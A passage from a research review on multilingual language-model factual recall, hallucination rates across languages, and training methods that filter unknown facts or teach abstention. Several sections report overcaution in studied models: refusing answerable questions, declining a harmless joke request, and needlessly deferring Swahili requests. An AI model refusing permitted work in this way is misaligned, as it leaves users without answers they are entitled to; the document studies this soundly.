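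In another part of the study, the researchers gave both models a short extra round of pretraining on translated TED talks, plus some Swahili and Bengali sentence pairs, without any fine-tuning on questions. Qwen's free-form accuracy on English facts fell from 75.8% to 56.5%, but its accuracy on English multiple-choice questions rose from 68.6% to 70.4%. The model evidently still had most of the facts but no longer stated them in the expected form. A similar drop after Swahili fine-tuning could look like forgetting if a researcher tested only free-form answers.

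Liu and colleagues also lowered English accuracy without teaching a model any facts. They used DCO to align English with Swahili and varied how much each language influenced the other:

| Balance between the languages | Change in English accuracy (points) | Change in Swahili accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | −4.8 | +2.3 |
| English follows Swahili | −11.7 | +0.2 |
| Swahili follows English | about 0 | +4.2 |

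Here the model lost correct English answers because training pulled them towards its less reliable Swahili ones. This differs from the interference that new facts cause, but the two can't be told apart from an English accuracy score. The last row is encouraging for developers, since Swahili improved with almost no loss in English when the influence ran mainly from English to Swahili.

### Other experiments that come close

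A search found no direct test outside English that sorts training facts by what the model knows in each language. Several studies have done one part of such a test.

Aijaz and colleagues labelled facts about Arab culture by what models knew in Arabic and in English. They set aside 20,003 of the facts to evaluate models trained with the help of these labels, but left that training to future work.

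*Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil model whose developers planned to use such labels to screen the facts in its fine-tuning data as known or unknown. They never generated that part of the data, and instead had the model look facts up with tools or read them in supplied passages. The model therefore provides no evidence on the effect of Tamil examples with unknown facts.

*Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) compares what happens inside models when they process known and unknown questions in several languages. Fine-tuning made the models better at telling the two apart, but the training task was to translate questions, so they learned no new answers.

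In the reverse direction, Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, trained Llama 3.1 70B on 100,000 statements about Korean culture. They used either the original Korean or an English translation, and in two further versions they added a sentence telling the model which language to think in. They then asked 1,345 multiple-choice questions about Korea in both languages:

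| Training data | Correct in Korean (%) | Correct in English (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5 | 62.8 |
| Korean statements | 65.3 | 62.9 |
| English translations | 64.3 | 64.6 |
| Korean statements with "Let's think in Korean" | 66.0 | 64.5 |
| Korean statements with the same instruction for English | 65.8 | 63.1 |

Training on the Korean statements changed almost nothing, and Kang and Kim suggest the model may already have known the relevant facts in Korean. If so, the English translations contained many facts that it knew in Korean but not in English. Training on the translations raised English accuracy by 1.8 points and lowered Korean accuracy by 1.3 points.

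One would expect this pattern if training on such facts improved access to them in the new language and slightly disturbed it in the old one. But the loss in Korean is about 17 questions, which could be chance. The researchers did not check which facts the model knew, and the training statements were not directly related to the test questions. The gain in English may therefore come more from greater familiarity with Korean subjects in English than from learning particular facts.

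*Multilingual Pretraining and Instruction Tuning Improve Cross-Lingual Knowledge Alignment, But Only Shallowly* (2024) compared instruction tuning in English with instruction tuning in several languages. Both lowered scores on factual questions, while scores on basic language abilities did not show the same drop. The multilingual data did less damage. One might have expected it to do more if translated examples were as harmful as unknown facts in English, but the researchers did not sort the examples by what the models knew. The multilingual set may have contained fewer unfamiliar facts, or its variety may have protected the models in some other way.

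## Hallucination rates measured across languages

Few researchers have fine-tuned a model and then counted its false answers in several languages. In *CCL-XCoT*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) did so with questions about Singapore. They fine-tuned two models, and language experts checked the answers in Chinese, Malay and Tamil.

### English training and Tamil answers

Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For the basic fine-tuning, they combined 10,000 English questions and answers about Singaporean culture with the English Alpaca set. They chose 500 factual test questions from the same source and translated them. An answer counted as free of hallucination only if it was complete and contained no factual error, which is stricter than counting false statements. For example, one question asked what Singapore's "kampong spirit" is and where it came from. An answer that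 correctly described this village sense of community but left out its origins would fail.

The researchers then added two stages of training. The first continues pretraining on translated text, with 100,000 sentence pairs and then 10,000 paragraph pairs for English and each of the other languages. Besides predicting the next token, the model learns to represent a sentence and its translation similarly. For an English sentence with representation $e_i$, in a batch of $T$ sentence pairs, training lowers

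$$-\log \frac{\exp(\operatorname{sim}(e_i, t_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} \exp(\operatorname{sim}(e_i, t_j)/\tau)}.$$

Here $t_i$ is the correct translation, the other $t_j$ are translations of other sentences, $\operatorname{sim}$ is cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss falls as the sentence gets closer to its own translation relative to the others. A matching term does the same in the opposite direction, from translation to sentence. This stage aligns the model's representations of whole sentences, unlike the consistency training in the PolyFact experiment, which aligned a model's answers.

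The second stage fine-tunes the model on about 3,000 examples per language, in which it reasons in English, answers in English and then gives the answer in the language of the question. ChatGPT wrote the reasoning and experts checked it. None of the examples covered facts in the test.

Zheng and colleagues also tested CrossIn, an earlier method that fine-tunes on machine-translated questions and answers. The table gives the percentage of answers free of hallucination:

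| Training | Gemma: Chinese | Malay | Tamil | Llama: Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English fine-tuning only | 9 | 16 | 1 | 4 | 18 | 2 |
| CrossIn | 50 | 51 | 28 | 49 | 53 | 26 |
| English-first reasoning | 48 | 55 | 38 | 50 | 41 | 43 |
| The same, after training on sentence pairs | 68 | 62 | 55 | 69 | 59 | 51 |
| The same, after sentence and paragraph pairs | 71 | 66 | 60 | 74 | 63 | 55 |

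For comparison, the researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a much larger model, without fine-tuning it. Its answers were free of hallucination 85% of the time in English, 50% in Malay, 42% in Chinese and 24% in Tamil. The small Llama model did better in all four languages after both stages, reaching 94% in English, but unlike the large model, it had extra training on Singapore.

The paper gives no scores for the small models before fine-tuning, so the Tamil scores of 1% and 2% do not show that English fine-tuning caused hallucinations. More than 90% of the hallucinated Tamil answers were unrelated to the question, which suggests that the models had trouble with Tamil itself. Even when a search system gave Gemma relevant passages, only 30% of its Tamil answers were free of hallucination.

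### How much of the gain comes from reasoning in English

English-first reasoning accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement. Averaged over the three languages, it raised Gemma's score from 9% to 47%, and both stages together raised it to 66%. For Llama, the averages were 8%, 45% and 64%. This agrees with Diskind and colleagues' finding that models recall more when they can reason in a language other than the question's.

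The English reasoning may not account for all of the improvement. The new examples also gave the models practice in answering in Chinese, Malay and Tamil, which the English-only training had not. CrossIn, which provides practice across languages without the reasoning steps, averaged 43% for both models. English-first reasoning clearly outperformed CrossIn only in Tamil, by 10 points for Gemma and 17 for Llama. A fairer test would train a model on the same 3,000 questions with direct answers in each language. Zheng and colleagues also did not measure hallucination after the translation stage without English-first reasoning, so the effect of that stage alone might be larger than it appears in the table.

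If the Tamil training questions were about as hard as the test questions, the models could answer almost none of them in Tamil before training. Hallucination on other Tamil questions still fell sharply after training, which is encouraging for developers who train on English-only facts, at least when the training answers go through English. But Gemma answered only about 5 of the 500 Tamil questions correctly after the English fine-tuning, so it had almost no correct answers to lose, and the experiment cannot measure damage to held-out facts known in Tamil.

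### Three surveys of finished models

Other researchers have measured hallucination in models that developers have already tuned and released. In an early example, *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024) asked six models of 7 to 72 billion parameters for biographies of 485 famous people in 19 languages. The model Mistral 7B then split each biography into short statements and judged whether Wikipedia supported each one. The score is the share of supported statements, with a penalty for biographies containing fewer than ten statements in total.

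The table shows the results when the researchers translated the biographies into English and compared them with English Wikipedia:

| Languages | Score (%) | Statements per biography |
|---|---|---|
| English | 71.8 | 82 |
| Five high-resource languages | 69.3 | 73 |
| Eight medium-resource languages | 61.3 | 59 |
| Five low-resource languages, including Swahili and Tamil | 47.6 | 34 |

The share of unsupported statements rises as training data becomes scarcer, but their number does not. These averages imply about 23 unsupported statements in an English biography and 18 in one written in a low-resource language. The unsupported share is higher in the low-resource biography because it contains only about 16 supported statements, compared with 59 in the English one.

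Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, found no such trend. They tested eleven open models of up to 9 billion parameters in 30 languages, using 51,133 questions that GPT-4 generated from Wikipedia articles in those languages. A detector based on Llama 3 8B compared the models' long answers with the articles and marked the tokens it classified as hallucinated.

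Because the detector makes mistakes, the researchers corrected its counts:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{P \cdot H}{R \cdot N}.$$

$H$ is the number of tokens the detector marked and $N$ is the total number of tokens. Precision, $P$, is the share of marked tokens that are hallucinated, and recall, $R$, is the share of hallucinated tokens the detector marks. If the detector marks 100 of 1,000 tokens, with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6, the estimated rate is $0.9 \times 100 / (0.6 \times 1{,}000) = 15\%$.

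Most models had an average hallucination rate between 7% and 12% across the languages. Sindhi, which has only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, had the lowest rate, at 5.8%, and Hebrew had the highest, at 16.8%. The rates did not correlate with a language's share of web text or the size of its Wikipedia. Models wrote longer answers in the languages they knew better, and these answers contained more hallucinated tokens but not a higher proportion of them. Models that officially supported more languages hallucinated more, although this correlation comes from only a handful of model families.

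The most recent of the three surveys, Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, covers English, German, Danish and Icelandic. Each prompt included a Wikipedia passage containing the answer, so the survey measures whether models stick to a text they have just read. A small classifier, trained on false answers written by GPT-5-mini, looked for unsupported tokens. The table gives the percentage of answers with at least one such token for the smallest and largest of the five models:

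| Language | Qwen3 0.6B | Cogito Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 7 | 3 |
| German | 17 | 6 |
| Danish | 52 | 8 |
| Icelandic | 60 | 19 |

Hallucination rates were higher in Danish and Icelandic for every model. Since the passage supplied the answer, a lack of stored facts cannot explain the difference. The models may read and write Icelandic less well, or the classifier may make more mistakes in it. Thoresen and Smart warn that false alarms could inflate the rates for lower-resource languages. Tokenizers split words in these languages into more pieces, which gives the classifier more chances to raise a false alarm.

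### Why the surveys disagree

The 30-language survey by Obaid ul Islam and colleagues left out Amharic, Aymara, Hausa and Tamil, where one would expect the worst results, because they found that GPT-4 wrote too poorly in those languages to produce the data for testing the detector. They also drew questions from each language's own Wikipedia, so the Sindhi and Hebrew questions covered different subjects. Chataigner and colleagues asked about the same people in every language, but most of these people were American or English-speaking, which may have widened the gap between languages.

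The high rate for Hebrew depends largely on the correction for detector error. The detector's recall in Hebrew was 33%, so the formula multiplies the share of marked tokens by about 2.5. Without the correction, the rates would be roughly 6.7% for Hebrew and 4.9% for Sindhi, a gap of less than 2 percentage points instead of 11. If the detector misses fewer hallucinations in real answers than it did in the test, the Hebrew estimate is too high.

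In that test, GPT-4 inserted errors into texts and labelled them. Human annotators labelled the same kind of text in five languages, and using their labels lowered the estimate for Llama 3 8B in German from 11.5% to 8.7%. The estimates based on human and GPT-4 labels correlated strongly overall (0.83). But both use the same tokens marked by the detector and differ only in the correction, so they would tend to agree even if the detector were unreliable.

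Asking the same short questions in each language gives a cleaner comparison. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested four models on capitals, countries and official languages. Llama 70B got about 86% of the capitals right in English, 74% in German, 44% in Hindi, 37% in Bengali and 31% in Urdu. Asked in English and German for the seat of Irion County, Texas, it correctly answered Mertzon, but in Hindi it answered "Albemarle". The researchers counted every answer that didn't match the expected one as a hallucination. In manual checks, this rule was correct for more than 95% of English answers and more than 88% of answers in other languages, so scoring errors cannot explain most of the drop.

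The choice of languages does not fully explain the 30-language survey's different result, because that survey also included Hindi and Urdu. Answer length may also matter, since a model writing a long answer can keep to facts it knows, which it cannot do when asked for one county's capital. The evidence that models give more false answers in lower-resource languages is therefore fairly strong for the short questions that a fine-tuning set typically contains.

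### Problems of judging answers outside English

The choice of reference text can change a score as much as the choice of language. In the biography survey, answers in medium-resource languages scored 61.3% when checked against English Wikipedia and 47.8% when checked against Wikipedia in the language of the answer. Local articles may omit facts that the answers state correctly. The second comparison also required Mistral to judge text in languages other than English, although Chataigner and colleagues had checked its judgements against human ones only in English. Even English Wikipedia did not always score 100% when they compared it with itself.

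Researchers commonly use language models as judges, but often do too little to check them. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* examined 33 papers that used language models as judges in multilingual or low-resource settings.

This 2026 survey found inconsistent results, too much trust in the judges and widespread reliance on a single judge model. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) reports that earlier studies found judges more lenient in lower-resource languages, which would hide some hallucinations. The false alarms that Thoresen and Smart describe would instead inflate the measured hallucination rate.

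Models that judge claims also depend on good evidence. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) tested models on 190 claims in English, German, Greek and Romanian. Misleading changes to the evidence cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in English from 80% to 17%, and losses were larger in languages with less data. Translating the Greek and Romanian claims into English closed much, but not all, of the gap between languages.

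Datta and colleagues trained detectors to recognise hallucinations from a model's internal signals. Those trained only on English lost much of their accuracy in other languages, but training on all the languages together restored most of it.

Scoring rules must also account for answers in the wrong language. *BHRAM-IL* (2025), a benchmark in Indian languages, counts these separately from factual errors. The best score on the benchmark was 0.44 under the main rule and 0.61 under a more lenient rule that corrects for language.

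Refusals also affect hallucination rates, because a model that declines to answer makes no false statement. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang et al., 2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 questions written by native speakers in 11 language groups. GPT-5.5 answered 55.1% of the questions correctly and 43.2% wrongly. Claude Opus 4.7 answered fewer correctly (39.5%), but also fewer wrongly (21.7%), because it declined more often. The questions differ between languages, so these figures cannot show which language has the most hallucinations.

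### Separating the effect of tuning

A finished model's errors come from a mix of facts it never learned, weak command of the language and the effects of tuning. The surveys provide some evidence that weak command of the language causes errors. Writing the biography prompts in English, while still requesting the answer in a low-resource language, raised the average score from 47.6% to 56.9%, though the models' stored knowledge was the same. Pletenev and colleagues found that tuning can also change how often a model declines to answer.

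An invented example shows why the final rates cannot reveal damage from tuning. Suppose a base model knows 700 of 1,000 facts in English and 300 in Swahili, always answers, and learns no new facts that appear in the test. The table compares two possible effects of tuning:

| Known facts lost in tuning | False answers in English | False answers in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in each language | 440 | 760 |
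| 40% in English, none in Swahili | 580 | 700 |

Swahili has more false answers in both cases, even though in the second case tuning did damage only in English. To measure the damage, researchers would have to repeat Kaplan and colleagues' comparison in each language. They would test the same base model, before and after tuning, on facts it already knew in that language. As in the English experiments, a second copy tuned only on known facts would show how much of the loss came from unknown ones.

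Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 100 English questions about the areas of places. With the same style of prompt, tuning lowered accuracy from 88% to 58% for Gemma 3 27B and from 72% to 64% for the older Gemma 2 27B. Given several attempts at each question, the base Gemma 3 answered 95% correctly at least once, and the tuned version 69%. Khalil and Mourad conclude that tuning made the model forget facts. But tuned models often vary their answers less, so some of those facts may still be in the weights.

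*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) counts the questions a model answered correctly before tuning but incorrectly afterwards. It reports forgetting rates of 7% to 23% on knowledge questions across four sizes of Qwen 2.5, but doesn't separate them by language. *MultiWikiQA* (2025) gives scores by language for base and tuned models, but its prompts include the passage containing the answer. A tuned Llama model scored 4 points lower than its base version in Arabic and 11 points higher in Acehnese, a language of Indonesia, with wide margins of error.

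Even a comparison of the right kind can mislead if researchers train only once or change the answer format. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in their random starting point scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a reasoning test. In a separate comparison, all twelve fine-tuned versions seemed to have lost about 3 points of common-sense ability. When the researchers asked the same questions in a stricter answer format, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. So a 3-point drop after a single Swahili training run would be weak evidence that the model had forgotten anything.

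## Limiting training answers to what the model knows, and in which language to check

Developers can try to prevent hallucination caused by unknown facts by removing those facts from the training answers before fine-tuning. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, did this with English instruction data. They broke each answer into claims, tested which ones the base model could recall, and removed the rest. Models trained on the edited answers made fewer false claims, but they also made fewer true ones and declined many more questions. With translated data, developers must also choose which language to test in, because a fact the model knows only in English would pass a test in English and fail one in Swahili.

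### How Recall Rewrite works

Their method, Recall Rewrite, uses the base model only to answer test questions. In the main experiment the base model was Qwen 3 4B. A stronger "teacher" model, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, does everything else. The training data was 3,468 English prompts and answers from OpenAssistant, a crowdsourced collection. Each answer goes through these steps:

1. The teacher splits the answer into claims and marks those that depend on stored knowledge. Opinions and conclusions that follow from the prompt stay in without a test.
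2. For each marked claim, the teacher writes five questions that make sense on their own.
3. The base model answers each question twice, giving ten answers per claim.
4. The teacher judges whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or has nothing to do with it.
5. The claim counts as known if at least two questions received a supporting answer and no more than two received a contradicting one.
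6. The teacher rewrites the answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

If $e_j$ and $d_j$ are the numbers of supporting and contradicting answers to question $j$, the test in step 5 is

$$|\{j : e_j \ge 1\}| \ge 2 \quad\text{and}\quad |\{j : d_j \ge 1\}| \le 2.$$

The thresholds allow for badly written questions. Some questions give the answer away, so one supporting answer is not enough to accept a claim. Others are so vague that several answers would be right, so a few contradicting answers are not enough to reject it.

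The test measures recall, so a true claim can fail it. One training answer correctly stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The base model's answer was 27% all ten times, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy, so the teacher deleted the claim. Across the dataset, the teacher removed 8,199 of the 39,853 claims that depended on stored knowledge, or about 21%, and turned 302 answers into refusals. Its work cost about $44.

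### Results in English

Becker and colleagues compared Recall Rewrite with three other ways of keeping training answers within the base model's knowledge. When a prompt asks for facts, FLAME (2024) replaces the supplied answer with one the base model wrote. UNIT (2025) keeps the supplied answer but removes claims that the base model gives a low probability. Evidence Rewrite, which the team designed, starts from the base model's answer and removes claims that Wikipedia does not support.

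They tested the tuned models on two sets of 500 prompts. WildHalu covers subjects such as medicines and software, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. The other set asks for biographies of people who do have one. Language models split the answers into claims and checked them against web pages or Wikipedia. The percentages leave out refusals:

| Training data | WildHalu: claims supported (%) | WildHalu: refusals | Biographies: claims supported (%) | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: refusals |
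|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 76.6 | 2 | 36.0 | 5,061 | 4 |
| FLAME | 73.0 | 6 | 34.0 | 5,066 | 6 |
| UNIT | 81.2 | 0 | 45.1 | 5,043 | 3 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 80.1 | 1 | 42.3 | 3,663 | 6 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2 | 55 | 56.2 | 2,561 | 252 |

FLAME did not help, probably because the base model's own answers contain false claims and training on them reinforces the errors. Recall Rewrite had the highest share of supported claims on both tests, but its biographies contained about half as many true claims as those from ordinary SFT. On WildHalu, true claims fell from 8,059 to 6,157.

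Much of the improvement on biographies came from declining to write about obscure people. For people both models wrote about, ordinary SFT averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims, while Recall Rewrite averaged 10.3 and 8.0, so the share of true claims rose from about 49% to 56%. Of the 20-point gain in the table, roughly 12 points came from declining to write about obscure people and 8 from writing more accurately. On WildHalu, most of the gain came from more accurate answers.

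Most of the refusals on biographies were justified. The Recall Rewrite model declined to describe 252 people, and for 224 of them, fewer than 40% of the ordinary model's claims were true. For example, the ordinary model had described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who won a television talent show. But on WildHalu, the Recall Rewrite model refused to describe the blood-clot drug Lovenox, although all 21 claims in the ordinary model's answer were correct. It also declined to write a joke about a tax official, because some of the 302 refusals in its training data were replies to requests for jokes and drawings.

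When the researchers reduced these refusal examples from 302 to 100, the model declined only 66 biographies, and the supported share fell from 56.2% to 43.9%, slightly below UNIT's. Recall Rewrite's lead over UNIT on biographies therefore seems to depend on teaching the model to refuse. On WildHalu, Recall Rewrite kept a small lead, at 82.8% against 81.2%.

### Changing only the share of known claims

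The comparison between methods changes several things at once, including the length of the answers and the number of refusals. Becker and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled test. They used the same prompts throughout, with 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals, and varied which of the knowledge claims they left in the ordinary answers:

| Known share of knowledge claims (%) | Claims per training answer | WildHalu: supported (%) | WildHalu: refusals | Biographies: supported (%) | Biographies: refusals |
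|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.5 | 84.7 | 97 | 51.8 | 214 |
| 50 | 13.8 | 78.7 | 45 | 39.5 | 13 |
| 0 | 12.6 | 79.0 | 22 | 39.1 | 4 |

Training only on known claims clearly reduced the share of false claims the model made. But a model trained on half known and half unknown claims did about as badly as one trained only on unknown claims. Gekhman and colleagues instead fitted a straight-line formula, in which each additional unknown example does the same harm. The result for the mixed dataset suggests that removing only some of the unknown claims may achieve little.

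All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, yet the first declined to write 214 biographies and the last only 4. A model seems to learn when to refuse only if its other training answers use only facts it knows. This is evidence that SFT on unknown facts teaches guessing, as well as causing the interference between facts that Kaplan and colleagues found. The test cannot separate the two effects because it did not measure how many previously known facts each model lost. It also covers only one base model and one dataset, and the length of the training answers varied somewhat.

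### Which language to check

All the training answers and probing questions were in English. To see what changes with translated data, take an invented answer about the Ras Mbuni lighthouse that makes four claims. The lighthouse stands on the Indian Ocean coast, it opened in 1884, local fishermen call it *Jicho* ("eye"), and its lamp is visible for 14 nautical miles. A developer translates the answer into Swahili and tests the base model with five questions per claim, once in English and once in Swahili. Each pair of numbers gives the questions with a supporting answer and those with a contradicting answer:

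| Claim | English test | Swahili test | Kept after English test | Kept after Swahili test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands on the Indian Ocean coast | 5, 0 | 4, 1 | yes | yes |
| Opened in 1884 | 4, 1 | 0, 5 | yes | no |
| Fishermen call it *Jicho* | 0, 4 | 4, 1 | no | yes |
| Visible for 14 nautical miles | 0, 5 | 0, 5 | no | no |

If the developer checks in English, the Swahili training answer will include the opening date, which the model can state only in English, and leave out the nickname, which it can state only in Swahili. Checking in Swahili corrects both mistakes. But if training on the date in Swahili would have helped the model use what it knows in English, checking in Swahili removes a useful example.

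The choice of test language could affect a large part of a dataset. In the earlier invented set of 100 translated examples, the model knew 64 of the facts in English, including 24 that it knew only in English. Filtering with an English test would keep all 64 examples, but 24 of them (37.5%) would be new to the model in Swahili. A Swahili test would keep 40, none of them new. If Swahili training behaves like the controlled experiment in English, a dataset with 37.5% unknown facts could cause much of the harm.

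For a developer who mainly wants to reduce hallucination, checking what the model knows in the target language is therefore the safer choice. The evidence for this is indirect, because it assumes that training on facts the model knows only in English has the same effect as training on facts it doesn't know at all. A developer who prefers to keep the English-only facts in the training data could limit the risk by using self-distillation, or by training the model to recall the fact in English before answering in Swahili.

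A Swahili test would need different settings, though, because Recall Rewrite's definition of a known claim is strict. Suppose that each answer is right with probability $p$, that the answers are independent, and that every wrong answer contradicts the claim. The claim survives only if both answers are right for at least three of the five questions, which has probability

$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}\,(p^2)^i\,(1-p^2)^{5-i}.$$

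| Chance that an answer is right | Chance that the claim survives |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 70% | 48% |
| 80% | 75% |
| 90% | 95% |

A fact that the model gets right half the time would nearly always fail a strict test. SliCK would probably label the same fact MaybeKnown, the category that gave the best overall accuracy in Gekhman and colleagues' English experiments. If many English-only facts are faintly known in Swahili, a strict test would remove nearly all of them. In English, however, a stricter test did reduce false claims. When Becker and colleagues required at least three questions with two supporting answers each, they kept 54% of the knowledge claims instead of 79%, and the supported share of biography claims rose from 43.9% to 49.8%. These results are compatible because Gekhman and colleagues measured how many questions a model answers correctly, while the supported share covers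 only the claims a model makes.

Weak command of a language could also make known claims look unknown. Even in English, 19% of the claims the teacher removed failed because too few answers supported them, although none contradicted them. In one case, the base model wrote about "language models" when the claim concerned large language models, and the teacher judged most of the answers unrelated. A base model that writes poor Swahili would probably give more unrelated answers, and the teacher might misjudge correct ones. The developer would then remove claims the model knows in Swahili.

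### Training a model to decline

Instead of removing an unknown fact, a developer can keep the question and train the model to express doubt. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) is an early version of this approach for English. It asks a model each training question and adds "I am sure" to the target answer if the model's answer matches it, and "I am unsure" if not. On MMLU, LLaMA 13B reached an average precision of 68.9% with this method, compared with 51.9% with ordinary fine-tuning. Average precision is higher when a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones.

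The main version of R-Tuning still trains the model on the unknown answers, because the statement of doubt comes after them. It could therefore cause the same forgetting as ordinary SFT, though the researchers trained for only one epoch, which may have limited the damage. They also tried replacing the answer with a statement of doubt, which avoids the problem.

After refusal training, models often decline questions they could have answered. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark that supplies models with search results, reports that such training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's rate of correct refusals from 35.7% to 89.3%. But the model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and was hardly more accurate on those than the untrained version. The benchmark may overstate this caution, because it also accepts answers from stored knowledge, while the training had taught the model to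 decline whenever the search results lacked the answer.

Refusal training may also miss many errors about familiar subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes hallucinations that draw on a model's associations with the subject from those that don't. A Llama model trained to refuse questions where its wrong answers didn't draw on such associations refused 82% of similar test questions, but only 28% of those where its wrong answers did.

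Facts a model knows only in English could easily lead to errors of this kind. A model asked in Swahili about the Ras Mbuni lighthouse might recognise the name and give a plausible but wrong colonial-era date. Even if refusal training prevented this, using *Sijui* ("I don't know") as the target answer would teach the model to decline a question whose answer is already in its weights.

### Recognising unknown questions in other languages

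A refusal learned in English is more likely to carry over to other languages if the model represents "I cannot answer this" similarly in all of them. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* looked for such a shared representation in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Its main test used pairs of questions in eight languages, one with a false assumption ("When did Google release ChatGPT?") and one without ("When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?"). For each language, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations which kind of question the model is processing.

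A probe trained on English was right 89% of the time in English but only 79% in Khmer, even at the layer of Qwen 2.5 7B where probes transferred best. Much of this gap came from a regular shift between the two languages. The researchers reduced it by adding the average difference between the languages to every representation. A linear projection worked better still. If the rows of $X_{\text{en}}$ and $X_{\text{km}}$ represent the same questions in English and Khmer, the method finds the matrix

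$$W = \arg\min_W \lVert X_{\text{en}} - X_{\text{km}}W \rVert^2.$$

Multiplying a new Khmer representation by $W$ makes it resemble an English one, so the English probe works on it. This nearly closed the gap between languages without changing the model's weights. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, the best accuracy was 88.2% for Khmer, with a probe trained on Malay, and 86.6% for Lao, with one trained on Thai.

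The models did not fully use this signal in their answers. The researchers asked only the questions with false assumptions, with and without a hint that something might be wrong:

| Language | Qwen 2.5 7B (%) | With hint (%) | Qwen 2.5 72B (%) | With hint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.6 | 41.5 | 58.5 | 72.1 |
| Vietnamese | 19.7 | 44.2 | 61.9 | 68.0 |
| Khmer | 8.2 | 11.6 | 33.3 | 44.9 |
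| Lao | 0.7 | 2.0 | 31.3 | 38.1 |

The hint helped in every language, but the smaller model still failed almost completely in Lao. The test contained no sound questions, so it does not show how often the hint would make a model reject one.

*More Capable, Less Faithful* (Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) found a similar pattern in mathematics. One probe recognised unsolvable problems in English, French and Greek about as well as separate probes for each language, or better. The models' behaviour varied more between languages. Llama 3.1 8B correctly called problems unsolvable more often in English than in French or Greek when the prompt allowed that answer. A version adapted to Greek caught more unsolvable problems in Greek than in English, but also called more solvable ones unsolvable.

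A shared signal of this kind may not help with English-only facts. Questions with false assumptions and unsolvable problems are unanswerable in every language, but the model can answer a question about an English-only fact when asked in English. If the signal mainly reflects whether the subject is familiar, it could be the same in both languages, and the model might answer in Swahili with unjustified confidence. To detect English-only facts, a probe would have to learn from questions labelled by whether the model knows the answer in Swahili.

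### Who would get more refusals

Methods for declining questions worked less well outside English. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested nine existing methods on machine-translated questions. They measured how often a model made the right decision, answering when its answer would be correct and declining when it would be wrong. For GPT-4 on MMLU, a method based on instruction tuning scored 78.9% in high-resource languages and 47.3% in low-resource ones. When asked for its confidence in low-resource languages, Aya 13B gave the same number, such as 0.8, for almost every question.

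Their own method has the model propose an answer, criticise it in three related languages and then decide whether to give it. With this method, GPT-4 scored 67.8% in low-resource languages, compared with about 62% for the best existing method. The score does not show which users get needless refusals, because a model that is wrong 60% of the time would score 60% by declining every question. *MKA* (Duwal) uses agreement between a model's answers in different languages to decide whether to decline. If the model knows a fact only in English, its answers would often disagree across languages, so this approach could also suppress a correct English answer.

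Nobody appears to have trained a model to decline unknown facts only in English and then measured how often it declines in Swahili. The closest evidence suggests that the behaviour would only partly carry over. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that training models in English to refuse harmful requests was not enough to make them safe in other European languages. This is only an analogy, because declining for lack of knowledge is a different behaviour.

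Overconfidence, however, does carry over between languages. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on data from high-resource languages and tested them on multiple-choice questions in up to 42 languages. In Yoruba, which was not in the training data, the tuned models became more confident but no more accurate. Averaged over all the languages, the gap between confidence and accuracy in Gemma 2 2B grew from 5 to 32 points after training on one dataset. Label smoothing, which trains a model to leave some probability for other answers, reduced the gap to 4 points without any low-resource data. It might also make a model less likely to make up answers in Swahili, although the researchers did not test refusals.

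Even ideal refusal training would give Swahili speakers more refusals than English speakers. If a model can answer 700 of 1,000 questions in English but only 300 of them in Swahili, and declines exactly those it cannot answer, it declines 300 in English and 700 in Swahili. It can answer at least 400 of those 700 in English.

Real systems may also refuse requests needlessly. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three commercial services classify 1,000 user requests in 51 languages. They simulated a system that acts on its own only when its confidence is at least 90% and otherwise passes the request to a person. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna correctly identified a request for the time with 98% confidence in English, but only 52% in Swahili and 30% in Javanese. Overall, the system would have passed 32% of all Swahili requests to a person despite classifying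 them correctly, compared with 22% of English ones.

Even when each language had its own threshold, set so that about 5% of accepted answers were wrong in each, the share of requests the services handled was still 17 to 19 percentage points higher in English than in the average other language. At the 90% threshold, translating requests into English first reduced the gap to about 1 point. These were classification tasks, so the gap may be larger or smaller for recalling facts in Swahili.

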